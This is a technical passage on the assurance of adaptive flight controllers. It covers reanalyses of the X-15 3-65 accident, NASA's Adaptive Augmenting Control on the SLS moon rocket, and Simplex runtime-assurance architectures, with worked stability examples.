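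They also thought that removing the mechanical backup could have helped. Its linkage let the pilot command more movement than the MH-96 had authority to produce, and commands that large saturated the MH-96's electronics. The backup had therefore made the adaptive controller more likely to behave incorrectly.

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They had no data recorded on the flight, so they took the sequence of events largely from the radio transcript. They assumed the electrical disturbance had reduced one tail surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the arc and went into a spinning dive with its gains in a limit cycle.

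The team then replaced the MH-96 with its own controller, which had a proof of stability. The design started from a conventional controller and measured the error, *e*, between the aircraft's response and the desired response given by a reference model. When a tail surface reaches its limit, the limit causes part of this error, and adapting to that part can make control worse. The new controller therefore calculated that part, *e*Δ, and adapted only to the remainder, *e* − *e*Δ. It also kept the learned parameters within a fixed bound. With this controller, the X-15 completed its flight despite the damaged surface.

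This shows that such a failure would have been enough to cause much of what happened, and that a later design could survive it, but it is weak evidence about the actual cause. The simulated surface stays damaged for the rest of the flight, whereas the real arcing stopped at 10:33:53, about 44 seconds before the tail began to oscillate. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, so it never entered the dive in which the real one broke up. Dydek and colleagues write that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that claim.

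The proof also relies on a model that limited how far the tail could move but not how fast, and the real tail reached its speed limit. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) includes both limits in its theory. In its simulation of an F-16 fighter, an adaptive controller that ignored the limits' effect on learning became unstable.

NASA reexamined the accident while developing a moon rocket whose controller, like the X-15's, adjusted its gain in flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed the accident, the only loss of a crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. In a companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the MH-96 to trace how failures of power, control and instruments had influenced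 the pilot's decisions.

Barshi and colleagues, members of the same team, concluded that the oscillation induced by the MH-96 had destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented it. A reconstruction like this works well for establishing who had which information and when. Working out what would have happened otherwise also requires a model of the aircraft, so they are right to say "probably".

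A further analysis, published in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017, attributed the oscillation to the interaction of filters meant to stop the controller from shaking the structure, an actuator at its maximum speed, and a natural motion of the aircraft that died away only slowly. It found that adaptation had not caused the oscillation.

The method was *describing-function analysis*, which replaces a nonlinear component, such as a speed-limited actuator, with the amplification and delay it would show for a sine wave of a given size and frequency. If *N* represents that component's amplification and delay, and *L* represents those of the rest of the loop, a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation) is possible wherever L × N = −1. Under this condition, a disturbance returns around the loop at full size and in time to reinforce itself. Solving the equation gives the approximate size and frequency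 of the oscillation. Engineers are still extending the method, and *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (Marino and Sodja, 2026) describes the combined effect of speed and acceleration limits as largely unexplored.

The development history supports this explanation. Late in the design, NASA found that the MH-96 needed a very deep filter to avoid shaking the tail structure, and that the filter's delay caused limit cycles. In the simple equation above, doubling the delay halves the critical gain. The engineers chose a compromise that lowered the whole range of permitted gains. An actuator moving at its top speed adds further delay, because it is still travelling towards the old target when the command reverses.

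The 2014 and 2017 findings are compatible because the gain changer was only one part of the MH-96. Switching off the MH-96 would have disabled both the filters and the high-gain loop, whether or not adaptation had started the oscillation. Thompson and Welsh's complaint also still holds, since a gain changer can fail to prevent an oscillation without having caused it. These findings do conflict with the 2008 simulation, in which a damaged tail surface starts the trouble and inadequate adaptation lets it continue. The later explanation fits the record better because it doesn't require damage that lasted after the arcing stopped.

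### Manual control with the controller still engaged

When Adams took the left-hand stick, he returned only the rockets to manual control, and the MH-96 kept moving the tail. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at the same time, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot. The tail had almost no effect at that altitude, so he could not have noticed the omission from how the aircraft handled. The oscillation came 92 seconds later, in thicker air, while he was recovering from a spin.

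The design contributed to the pilot's error by splitting the decision to fly by hand into two actions and giving him little help in noticing that he had completed only one. The cockpit gave no warning of the disarmed rockets, the lost yaw damper or the unstable tail. Thompson and Welsh add that he never turned the gain down by hand either. They cite as reasons the lack of any warning, the violent motion and the acceleration forces.

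The arcing was also a *common-cause failure*, a single event that both creates the need for a fallback and disables it. It degraded the MH-96, giving Adams a reason to fly by hand, but it also made the instruments he needed to do so unreliable. He had no backup source for that information at that altitude.

Disengaging the MH-96 might not have saved the pilot. By the time the tail began to oscillate, he was upside down in a steep dive at more than four times the speed of sound, with 17 seconds left, and the aircraft was hard to control without damping. Disengaging the MH-96 earlier, when he changed sticks, would have left him to re-enter the atmosphere without damping, which was also dangerous. Dropping to the fixed-gain channels alone looks better than either choice, though none of these analyses tested it. Barshi and colleagues think the best opportunity came much earlier, and that the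 flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

The original accident board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and screening future pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. NASA also installed an attitude display in the control room so that controllers could see which way the aircraft was pointing. Both instruments depended on data transmitted from the aircraft, and on flight 3-65 the arcing had put noise into every data channel.

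## NASA's moon rocket: an adaptive gain held close to a conventional controller

NASA reopened the X-15 accident for its moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The rocket first flew in November 2022 on Artemis I, without a crew, and launched four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. It steers by swivelling its engines. Its base system is a conventional controller whose gains engineers choose before launch for each stage of the ascent, much as NASA did for the Saturn rockets. The intelligent layer, *Adaptive Augmenting Control* (AAC), multiplies that controller's commands by a number that normally stays close to one.

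A long rocket bends in flight, and its liquid fuel sloshes. Gyroscopes attached to the structure register some of the bending as if the whole rocket were turning. The controller then swivels the engines to correct a turn that isn't happening, which can make the bending worse. Engineers filter the readings to prevent this, but the filters work only if the predicted bending frequencies are about right. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (2023) describes a Conestoga rocket in 1995 for which one of these predictions was wrong. Its steering went into a limit cycle, used up its hydraulic fluid and stopped working. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues think a feature like adaptive augmenting control (AAC) might have saved it, along with a Pegasus XL in 1994 and a Delta III in 1998.

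The idea dates from work on Ares I, an earlier NASA rocket. Analysis showed that a conventional controller would be good enough for Ares I, so adaptation was meant from the start to protect against errors in the models. The case for it was stronger on the SLS, where the conventional controller met every stability requirement but with little margin, according to *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014).

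The first aim of AAC is to do no harm, which means not interfering with the conventional controller while it is working well. AAC should strengthen the commands if the rocket responds sluggishly and weaken them if the structure or fuel begins to oscillate. Once the problem has passed, the rocket should return to conventional control.

### A gain that drifts back to one

AAC compares the rocket's motion with a simple onboard model of how the rocket should respond, and raises the multiplier when a large mismatch suggests that the rocket is sluggish. A second part, the *spectral damper*, measures the power of the steering commands at the frequencies where bending, sloshing and overworked actuators show up, and lowers the multiplier when that power is high.

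The developers took the idea for the spectral damper from the MH-96 and similar controllers of the early 1960s. The MH-96 pushed its gain to the verge of oscillation, but the developers made it a principle never to do this.

In simplified form, AAC follows this law:

(1/c) dk/dt = Ke·ye − Ks·ys − (k − 1)

Here *k* is the multiplier and *t* is time. The signal *ye* measures the mismatch with the onboard model, and *ys* is the power found by the spectral damper. The constants *Ke* and *Ks* weight these two signals, and *c* sets how quickly *k* responds. Roll, pitch and yaw each have their own *k*.

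When both signals vanish, only the last term remains, and dk/dt = −c(k − 1). If *k* is above 1, the right-hand side is negative and *k* falls. If *k* is below 1, it rises. Starting from a value k₀, the solution is

k(t) = 1 + (k₀ − 1)e^(−ct)

Suppose *c* is 0.5 per second, a value chosen only for illustration, and a disturbance has pushed *k* up to 2. Four seconds after the disturbance ends, *k* is 1 + e^(−2), or about 1.14. After ten seconds it is within 1% of 1. If the signals hold steady, *k* settles at 1 + Ke·ye − Ks·ys, which is 1.5 when, for example, Ke·ye is 0.6 and Ks·ys is 0.1.

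Many systems revert by switching abruptly to another controller, which requires a monitor and a trigger threshold. AAC needs neither for its ordinary return to the base controller, because the law itself starts that return as soon as the signals weaken. The return also removes much of the difficulty Wilkinson and colleagues had with their example controller, whose learned values depended on every flight it had made. A tester knows that AAC starts each flight at *k* = 1 and that the effects of any disturbance on *k* fade within seconds.

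### Limits taken from the stability margin

The SLS can become unstable if its gain is too low, because the air can turn the rocket faster than the engines correct it. It can also become unstable if the gain is too high, because the steering can excite bending or sloshing. Rocket engineers therefore require a *gain margin*, usually enough for the gain to halve or double before the loop becomes unstable. They express this margin in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the gain ratio, so doubling is about +6 dB and halving is about −6 dB.

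The early versions of AAC kept *k* between 0.5 and 2.0 to match this guideline. Because *k* multiplies the command, a value of 1.5 has nearly the same effect as setting the gain 50% higher before launch, and engineers can use standard tools to check whether the rocket would be stable at that setting. Adaptive controllers more often add a separate signal to the command, which has no equivalent gain setting. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) explains that the match with 6 dB is approximate because the multiplier does not act on the entire command.

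Limiting a layer's authority in this way is itself an assurance method, because engineers can show that the rocket will tolerate whatever *k* does without having to predict it. But the method uses up margin that the rocket may need for something else. Suppose the rocket is stable at any constant multiplier from 0.4 to 2.5. If a fault drove *k* to 2, the rocket would still be stable, though a further rise of 25% would take it to the edge. If a modelling error had already lowered the upper limit to 1.8, the same fault would make the rocket unstable. The limits protect against a faulty layer when the rocket behaves roughly as predicted, but they don't guarantee safety if the layer and the model are both wrong.

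Checking constant values isn't enough either, because a gain that keeps changing can destabilise a system even if every value it passes through would be safe if held constant. A child makes a swing go higher in a similar way, by shifting position at the right moments. The 2017 assessment therefore used the *circle criterion*, a test that gives a range within which a gain can vary without causing instability. The test is conservative, since a system that fails it may still be stable. It also assumes that the gain doesn't depend on past behaviour, whereas AAC's depends on the previous few seconds. VanZwieten and colleagues treat the limits on the gain as a fail-safe measure and recommend tightening them if they exceed the range this test gives.

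### Changes before the first flight

The version that flew on Artemis I calculates Ke·ye − Ks·ys + 1, limits the result to a minimum and a maximum, and then smooths it with a filter. If the filter is a simple first-order one and the result stays within the limits, this is equivalent to the law above.

The actual filter is second-order, so it suppresses rapid changes more strongly. The developers chose it partly because the gain could go into a limit cycle when the adaptation pushed it against its limits. They also added a filter that removes constant errors from *ye*, because a large, steady error could otherwise hold *k* at its maximum indefinitely. In 2014 AAC was active only until the boosters separated, but on Artemis I it ran until the main engines shut down, about eight minutes after liftoff.

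The limits used on that flight are not public. VanZwieten and colleagues call them kmin and kmax in their description of the final design but give values, 0.5 and 2.0, only for the early version. The same range still appears in the 2017 assessment, after most of the redesign, so the flight probably used it, but the engineers could have narrowed it later.

### Verifying a layer that rarely acts

Engineers normally verify a rocket's controller in two ways, and neither reveals much about AAC. In *frequency-domain analysis*, they calculate how much the control loop amplifies and delays a disturbance at each frequency to find the stability margins. The method requires a *linear* system, in which doubling the input doubles the output, so engineers usually use a linear approximation of the system's behaviour for small errors. But AAC responds to the square of the error, which is tiny when the error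 is small (0.01 squared is 0.0001). The approximation therefore drops the error-driven adaptation, and the engineers end up analysing the conventional controller with a fixed multiplier.

The other standard method is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which simulates thousands of flights with random variations. For the SLS, a typical set varies about 450 quantities, including winds, thrust, mass and the movement of the fuel. The conventional controller could handle all these combinations, which left little for AAC to correct. Even when the engineers doubled most of the variations, AAC had only a small effect on performance, except as the boosters burned out. The two boosters can then lose thrust at different rates and pull the rocket sideways, which AAC helped to correct.

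These results support the claim that AAC does no harm in ordinary conditions. The SLS programme and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out technical reviews across the agency, spent two years on a separate stability assessment to find out whether it helps in bad conditions. The assessment ended in August 2016 and led to changes in the algorithm. It was not fully independent, because VanZwieten and Wall, who wrote it up with Hannan, had both worked on the design.

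One part of the assessment was a *Lyapunov* proof, the standard way to show that an adaptive controller is stable. It involves finding a quantity that behaves like energy and showing that it keeps decreasing, so the errors must die away. AAC's original design had no such proof, because one signal drove the adaptation while the multiplier acted on another. The assessors proposed changes that made a proof possible. The proof covers the terms that raise *k* and return it to one, but does not account for the limits on *k*. It shows that these terms push the rocket towards stability even if the conventional controller alone would be unstable. With the return term included, errors shrink to a small value, though not necessarily to zero.

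It also leaves out the spectral damper, because nobody had a proof technique that could handle it. The SLS engineers studied the damper with describing functions, an approximate method later used to help explain the X-15's final oscillation. The part of AAC that calms an oscillating structure therefore has weaker mathematical support than the part that speeds up a sluggish rocket's response.

The assessment also measured stability margins directly. Engineers ran a detailed simulation, raised or lowered the fixed gain until the rocket went out of control, and repeated this with AAC on. AAC increased the margins by an average of 5 dB, so the gain could be wrong by a further factor of about 1.8. But it also made the rocket slightly less tolerant of delays in the loop.

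Finally, the team wrote 48 "stressing cases", simulated emergencies that would force AAC to act. An example from Wall and colleagues combines severe winds, an unexpectedly unstable rocket and an engine stuck at full deflection when the air pressure on the rocket is highest. Without AAC, the rocket exceeded its structural load limit. With it on, AAC raised *k*, kept the load well below the limit, and returned *k* to one after the disturbances subsided. In another case, the main bending motion became unstable. AAC lowered *k* and held the bending to a small, harmless oscillation until the instability passed.

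These cases are the best evidence that AAC can save a rocket. Their main weakness, which VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge, is that there may be failures nobody has thought of. The team also looked for cases in which AAC could not recover the rocket, which makes the favourable results more credible.

### Rocket trajectories on a fighter jet

In late 2013, AAC was the only part of the SLS autopilot that had never flown. NASA tested it on a piloted F/A-18, a fighter jet that responds much faster than a large rocket. An additional controller cancelled the jet's natural behaviour in pitch and made it move like the SLS, while prototype SLS software steered it. On each run, the jet started with its nose about 35 degrees up and pitched slowly down for around 70 seconds. NASA's counts of these runs range from 95 to more than 100.

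The results largely matched the simulations. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes one scenario in which the simulated rocket met a sudden change of wind with two engines stuck at full deflection. It broke up with AAC off and recovered with AAC on. The engineers also removed the filters that normally keep the controls from shaking the jet's structure and deliberately made one of its vibrations unstable. AAC suppressed the vibration, and this was an unusually good test because the vibration was real rather than simulated.

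Two test pilots steered by hand on 25 of the runs. Crews might one day need to steer manually, although NASA had no official design for this at the time. Brisk stick movements contained some of the frequencies that the spectral damper treats as a sign of bending or sloshing, so they lowered *k*. The simulated rocket then responded less, the pilot pushed harder, and *k* fell further. On one run with simulated failures, *k* swung between its minimum and maximum, and the pilot reported oscillations that seemed to be growing.

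The MH-96 had the same known problem, as busy piloting could also lower its gain. The design assumes that activity in the damper's frequency band means the gain is too high, but Hanson and colleagues found that a pilot can also cause such activity. They add that some unmodelled motion of the rocket might too, although nobody had identified one for the SLS.

AAC helped in some of these runs. When the simulated fuel was sloshing badly, a pilot lost the rocket without AAC but completed the trajectory with it. The prototype steering was also poor with or without AAC, so adaptation did not cause all the problems. But the pilots avoided the worst interactions only by learning to steer gently, and a crew would probably take over only after something had failed, when people tend to steer more aggressively. Hanson and colleagues therefore recommended against combining AAC with manual steering unless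 engineers changed the design. If a person is the fallback, the adaptive layer has to be compatible with human steering or disconnected during manual control.

### Artemis I and Artemis II

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, with AAC active. The multipliers generally stayed within 10% of one. The yaw multiplier moved further from one between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, as the boosters burned out, but stayed well within the range that Monte Carlo simulations had predicted. The rocket had no unplanned changes of attitude. According to *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023), NASA engineers said the flight looked just like their simulations.

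The one informative difference from predictions was that the roll multiplier was more active after the boosters separated. The likely cause was friction in the joints on which the engines swivel. Engineers had long assumed that this friction was negligible, because the joints came from the Space Shuttle, until they fired the engines on a test stand in 2021, about five years after the stability assessment. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) reports that models with pessimistic assumptions about friction predicted a possible limit cycle in which the engines would swing by about 0.1 degrees every five to ten seconds. NASA judged this harmless and accepted it for the first flight. The flight data contain small, persistent movements consistent with friction but no clear limit cycle.

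The friction did no damage, but it shows how much even a long verification programme depends on its models. Two years of stability analysis and thousands of simulated flights had left out the friction, which was large enough to change the layer's behaviour in flight.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026. An early assessment by NASA (2026) reports that the rocket met its objectives and delivered the crew's spacecraft precisely to its intended orbit. It does not mention AAC, and NASA does not appear to have published the multipliers from that flight. AAC was probably active, because Hawkins and Ahmad, in *Guidance Modifications and Enhancements for Space Launch System Block-1*, expected the guidance and control algorithms to be largely similar on the two missions, and removing AAC would have meant verifying a different controller for the first crew. But this is an inference, and the precise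 arrival in orbit can't confirm it, because the conventional controller could have achieved that alone.

### How much a bounded gain can rescue

A smooth flight is good evidence that AAC does no harm but almost no evidence that it can save a rocket, because *k* hardly moves during such a flight. Two successful flights are also too few to show much about reliability. At 95% confidence, they show only that the probability of a serious control failure is below about 78% per flight (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The real figure is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the analysis, the simulations and the F/A-18 tests.

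Bounded authority also limits the help AAC can give. The rocket in the earlier example needs at least 0.4 of its normal gain. If damage reduces the effect of its steering to 30%, the conventional controller will lose it. Doubling the commands brings the gain back to 0.6, and the rocket survives as long as the engines can swivel far enough to carry out the doubled commands. If the damage leaves only 15%, doubling gives 0.3, and the rocket is lost even with AAC at its maximum. A wider limit could cover that case, but it would also let a faulty layer do more harm to a healthy rocket.

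The F/A-18 tests included a failure that AAC could not prevent. The simulated rocket had too high a gain and an unstable bending motion. AAC stabilised it in simulation, but in flight the instability was stronger because the jet's control surfaces were more effective than modelled. AAC lowered the gain, but the bending still exceeded the structural limit, though considerably later than with AAC off.

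In emergencies like these, the conventional controller is not a safe fallback, because it would lose the rocket sooner. AAC returns to it only as the signs of trouble fade. If they don't, the crew's last resort is to abort and escape in their spacecraft. Delaying a break-up could still save the crew, and Hanson and colleagues count extra time for an abort among AAC's possible benefits. Artemis I did not test AAC in combination with an abort. The rocket's abort software was only monitoring, and Sloss reports that nothing came close to its limits.

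## The Simplex architecture: switching from an unverified controller to a verified one

The adaptive gain on NASA's moon rocket can do only limited harm, because it scales the commands of a conventional controller. A neural network that flies an aircraft by itself can command anything the controls allow, so something else has to take control away from it before it does harm. The best-known design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade a control system's software while the system was running.

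### Sha's proposal

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter anything in it, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, and the fast program can at worst cause a delay.

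Nobody can check a command to an aircraft's elevator this way, because there is no simple test of whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the aircraft. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The *advanced controller*, which is the intelligent layer, proposes a command. Nobody has verified this controller.
2. The *baseline controller*, which is the fallback, has a command of its own ready. It performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
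3. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that the advanced controller's command would produce.
4. If the fallback could still recover the system from that state, the monitor lets the command through, however odd it looks. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

A Simplex monitor checks the aircraft itself, whereas the monitors on the X-15 checked the controller's components. The source of a bad command therefore doesn't matter, whether it is a bug, a poorly trained network or a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

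Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. This arrangement limits the normal controller, which should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise, even where the normal controller could safely go further.

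### Safe states that are already lost

The *safe set* contains all the states in which no harm is occurring. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the safe set. It is usually smaller, because a physical system keeps moving after the fallback takes over. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set, and the boundary at which it switches is the *trigger threshold*.

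A system with one variable shows how far apart these boundaries can be. Let *x* be the tilt of a balancing machine, in arbitrary units, and *u* the push from its controller:

dx/dt = x + u

Without a push, any tilt doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The machine hits something if |x| reaches 3. The fallback can push with a strength of up to 2 in either direction, and the advanced controller up to 1.

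At x = 1.5, the fallback's full push gives dx/dt = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the tilt shrinks. At x = 2, the push only holds the tilt steady. At x = 2.5, the tilt still grows despite the full push, at first by 0.5 per second, and it reaches 3 about 0.7 seconds later. A tilt of 2.5 is safe in the sense that the machine hasn't hit anything yet, but the fallback can no longer prevent a collision. It can recover only from |x| below 2. Moving the obstacle from 3 to 10 would not change that limit, though a stronger fallback would raise it.

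Switching also takes time. Suppose *d* seconds pass between the moment the tilt crosses the threshold θ and the moment the fallback acts, and the advanced controller pushes the wrong way throughout. Then dx/dt = x + 1, and the tilt when the fallback acts is

x(d) = (θ + 1)e^d − 1

This has to be below 2, so θ < 3e^(−d) − 1. The 3 is the sum of the two controllers' authorities and equals the safe limit only by coincidence. The threshold θ must be below 1.46 for a delay of 0.2 seconds and below 0.82 for 0.5 seconds. At a delay of about 1.1 seconds, this upper bound on θ falls to zero, and engineers cannot let the advanced controller run at all.

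Restricting the advanced controller's authority allows a higher threshold. With a delay of half a second, cutting the authority from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on the threshold from 0.82 to 1.02. Raising the authority from 1 to 2 lowers the limit to 0.43.

A monitor that checks each command can be less strict, because its limit doesn't have to allow for the worst possible command. The methods that Phan, Grosu and colleagues list in *Neural Simplex Architecture* include simulating one step ahead or, if the system's behaviour is uncertain, computing every state it could reach in that step. Suppose each command lasts 0.2 seconds and the tilt is 1.5, where a fixed threshold of 1.46 would already have triggered the switch. The monitor can allow a push of −1, which would leave the tilt at 1.61, but must block a push of +1, which would take it to 2.05.

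### The safety argument and its assumptions

The proof that a Simplex system stays safe uses induction on the monitor's checks. The system starts in the recoverable set. Suppose it is still there at some later check. If the advanced controller's command can lead only to recoverable states before the next check, the monitor allows it, and the system is in the recoverable set at the next check too. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The fallback can't lead the system out of the recoverable set, because a state is recoverable only if the fallback would keep the system safe from then on. So the system is in the recoverable set at every check, and all recoverable states are safe.

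The Simplex proof, like the "corridor" proofs of Nafz and colleagues, assumes nothing about the advanced controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof. This is the main attraction of Simplex for software that nobody can verify.

But the proof also depends on five assumptions: a correct model, accurate measurements, disturbances no larger than planned, a timely switch and a working fallback. The table shows what happens to the balancing machine when one of them fails. The threshold is 1.4 and the planned delay is 0.2 seconds, a sound design if all five assumptions hold. The advanced controller pushes the wrong way at full strength in every row.

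| What differs from the plan | Tilt when the fallback acts | Recoverable below | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.93 | 2.0 | Recovers |
| The tilt grows 25% faster than modelled (dx/dt = 1.25x + u) | 2.02 | 1.6 | Lost |
| The sensor reads 0.2 too low | 2.18 | 2.0 | Lost |
| A steady wind adds a push of 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.7 | Lost |
| The switch takes 0.5 seconds | 2.96 | 2.0 | Lost |
| The fallback can push with only 1.5 | 1.93 | 1.5 | Lost |

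Designers can plan for such errors by lowering the threshold. Allowing for a wind of 0.3 lowers it by 0.3, and allowing for a sensor error of 0.2 lowers it by another 0.2. With a half-second delay, that leaves a threshold of 0.32, about a tenth of the safe limit. Margins like these protect the machine but take away most of the range in which the advanced controller was meant to be useful.

Recovery from near the edge is also slow. From a tilt of 1.99, the fallback takes about five seconds to bring the machine back to 0.5, and all five assumptions must hold throughout.

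Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault on a stated list. The difficult faults are those that nobody lists, such as the arcing probe on the X-15.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, object that the original work on Simplex, and much recent work, assumes a verified fallback and a correct switch. This criticism is fair, because those are the hard parts. Engineers can compute the recoverable set of the balancing machine with one line of algebra, but they may have no practical way to compute the set for an aircraft with a dozen interacting variables. Most variants of Simplex are attempts to get around this problem.

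### Checking a backup plan at run time

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require the fallback to be verified in advance. When the advanced controller proposes a command, an unverified planner produces a backup plan that starts with that command and ends with the system in a state where it can safely stay indefinitely. For a car, that could mean being stopped at the roadside.

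The monitor then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

The same kind of induction proves that this is safe. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one. This holds even if the advanced controller and the planner are both wrong. But a monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, so the paper adds a second theorem. If the advanced controller's commands always leave a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan, then the advanced controller stays in control the whole time.

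Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. Their planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had been analyzed mostly for two aircraft, so mistakes with larger groups were likely. In a three-aircraft test using the networks alone, two aircraft passed 175 feet (53 m) apart, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the run-time check set to 1,500 feet, the aircraft came no closer than 1,602 feet.

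With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checked version let them pass at 1,600 feet, which disrupted their routes much less. Fifteen aircraft, described by 240 variables, crossed with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. They formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A margin of six inches was enough because the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft exactly. Real aircraft would need a larger margin. In a simpler study with seven robots, the team allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by computing every position the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. Nobody has an equally fast method for large nonlinear systems such as the group of fifteen aircraft.

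This approach takes a lot of computing time. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating one minute ahead for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. Several processors could share the work. A late result isn't dangerous, because the aircraft keep following the stored plan, but if most results are late, the advanced controller will rarely be used.

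The plan also needs a safe place to end, and some systems don't have one. The balancing machine falls over under any constant push unless it is perfectly balanced, so a list of fixed commands can't keep it upright for long. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a plan could end near a stable point, where a simple feedback controller takes over. Someone has to prove that this controller works, which brings back a small part of the verification the method was meant to avoid.

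### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays off after a switch until a person turns it on again. This is cautious, but a robot on a long mission may then have to finish with its lower-performing controller. If the advanced controller instead regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers can alternate rapidly at the switching boundary.

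Phan and colleagues set a stricter condition for returning control to the neural network than for taking it away. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a fallback that begins by braking as hard as possible. The stopping distance at speed *v* and deceleration *a* is v²/(2a), which is 0.2 metres at top speed. The team adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres and one centimetre for what the sensors may miss. At top speed, the fallback takes over when the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The neural network gets control back only when no obstacle is within 0.81 metres.

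While the fallback drives, the network keeps generating commands, and a training program penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without any protection. Retraining reduced the number of runs that would have triggered the switch from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles never moved, so these figures are weak evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar terrain. The team also retrained a controller for a simulated artificial pancreas in this way.

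Another of their experiments, on a simulated pendulum, matters for any software trained behind a safety switch. In one version, a safe command replaced each unrecoverable one, and the training used only the replacement. The trained network still produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. In the other, the training penalised the network's own unrecoverable commands, and the trained network produced none. A controller trained without a penalty for its errors can come to depend on the fallback, which then has to act far more often than its designers expected.

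As with the cooling software that changed daily, performance measured before retraining may not hold afterward.

### Enlarging the recoverable set

Engineers can usually prove that the fallback works from only part of the true recoverable set, because their calculations are conservative. As a result, the fallback can take over when it doesn't need to. One remedy is *reachability analysis* during operation, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) combined this analysis with a calculation made in advance. For an inverted pendulum with limited force, the region that could be verified was more than twice as large as with an earlier method. The computation could run on small embedded processors.

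Maderbacher and colleagues let the proven set grow while the system runs. When the advanced controller's next command would take the system out of the set, the software tries to prove that the fallback would also be safe from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds the new states to the set permanently. If it fails, it looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and adds the patch to the fallback. The fallback takes over only if both attempts fail. In a small example where a variable had to stay between −3 and 8, the set initially covered −1 to 2. A new proof extended it to 4, and two patches extended it to 8.

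Another test used a simulated car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racing circuits. The fallback steered the car to the middle of the track and stopped it. Computing the first recoverable set took about 20 minutes, each further proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each.

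Trying to prove larger areas at a time cut the number of successful extensions from 2,945 to 803 and raised the number of fallback interventions from 123 to 268, because the more ambitious proofs failed more often. Patching was much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing this work in a simulator before the system goes into use.

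The proofs hold for a simulated car that could change speed instantly and whose headings came in steps of 10 degrees. A real racing car needs a long distance to brake, and that distance determines whether a state is recoverable.

### When damage makes the model wrong

All these methods rely on a model of the undamaged system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can make the fallback unsuitable at the moment it is needed. Their design adds a second monitor, which compares the system's motion with the model's prediction. For the balancing machine, it would calculate

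r = dx/dt − x − u

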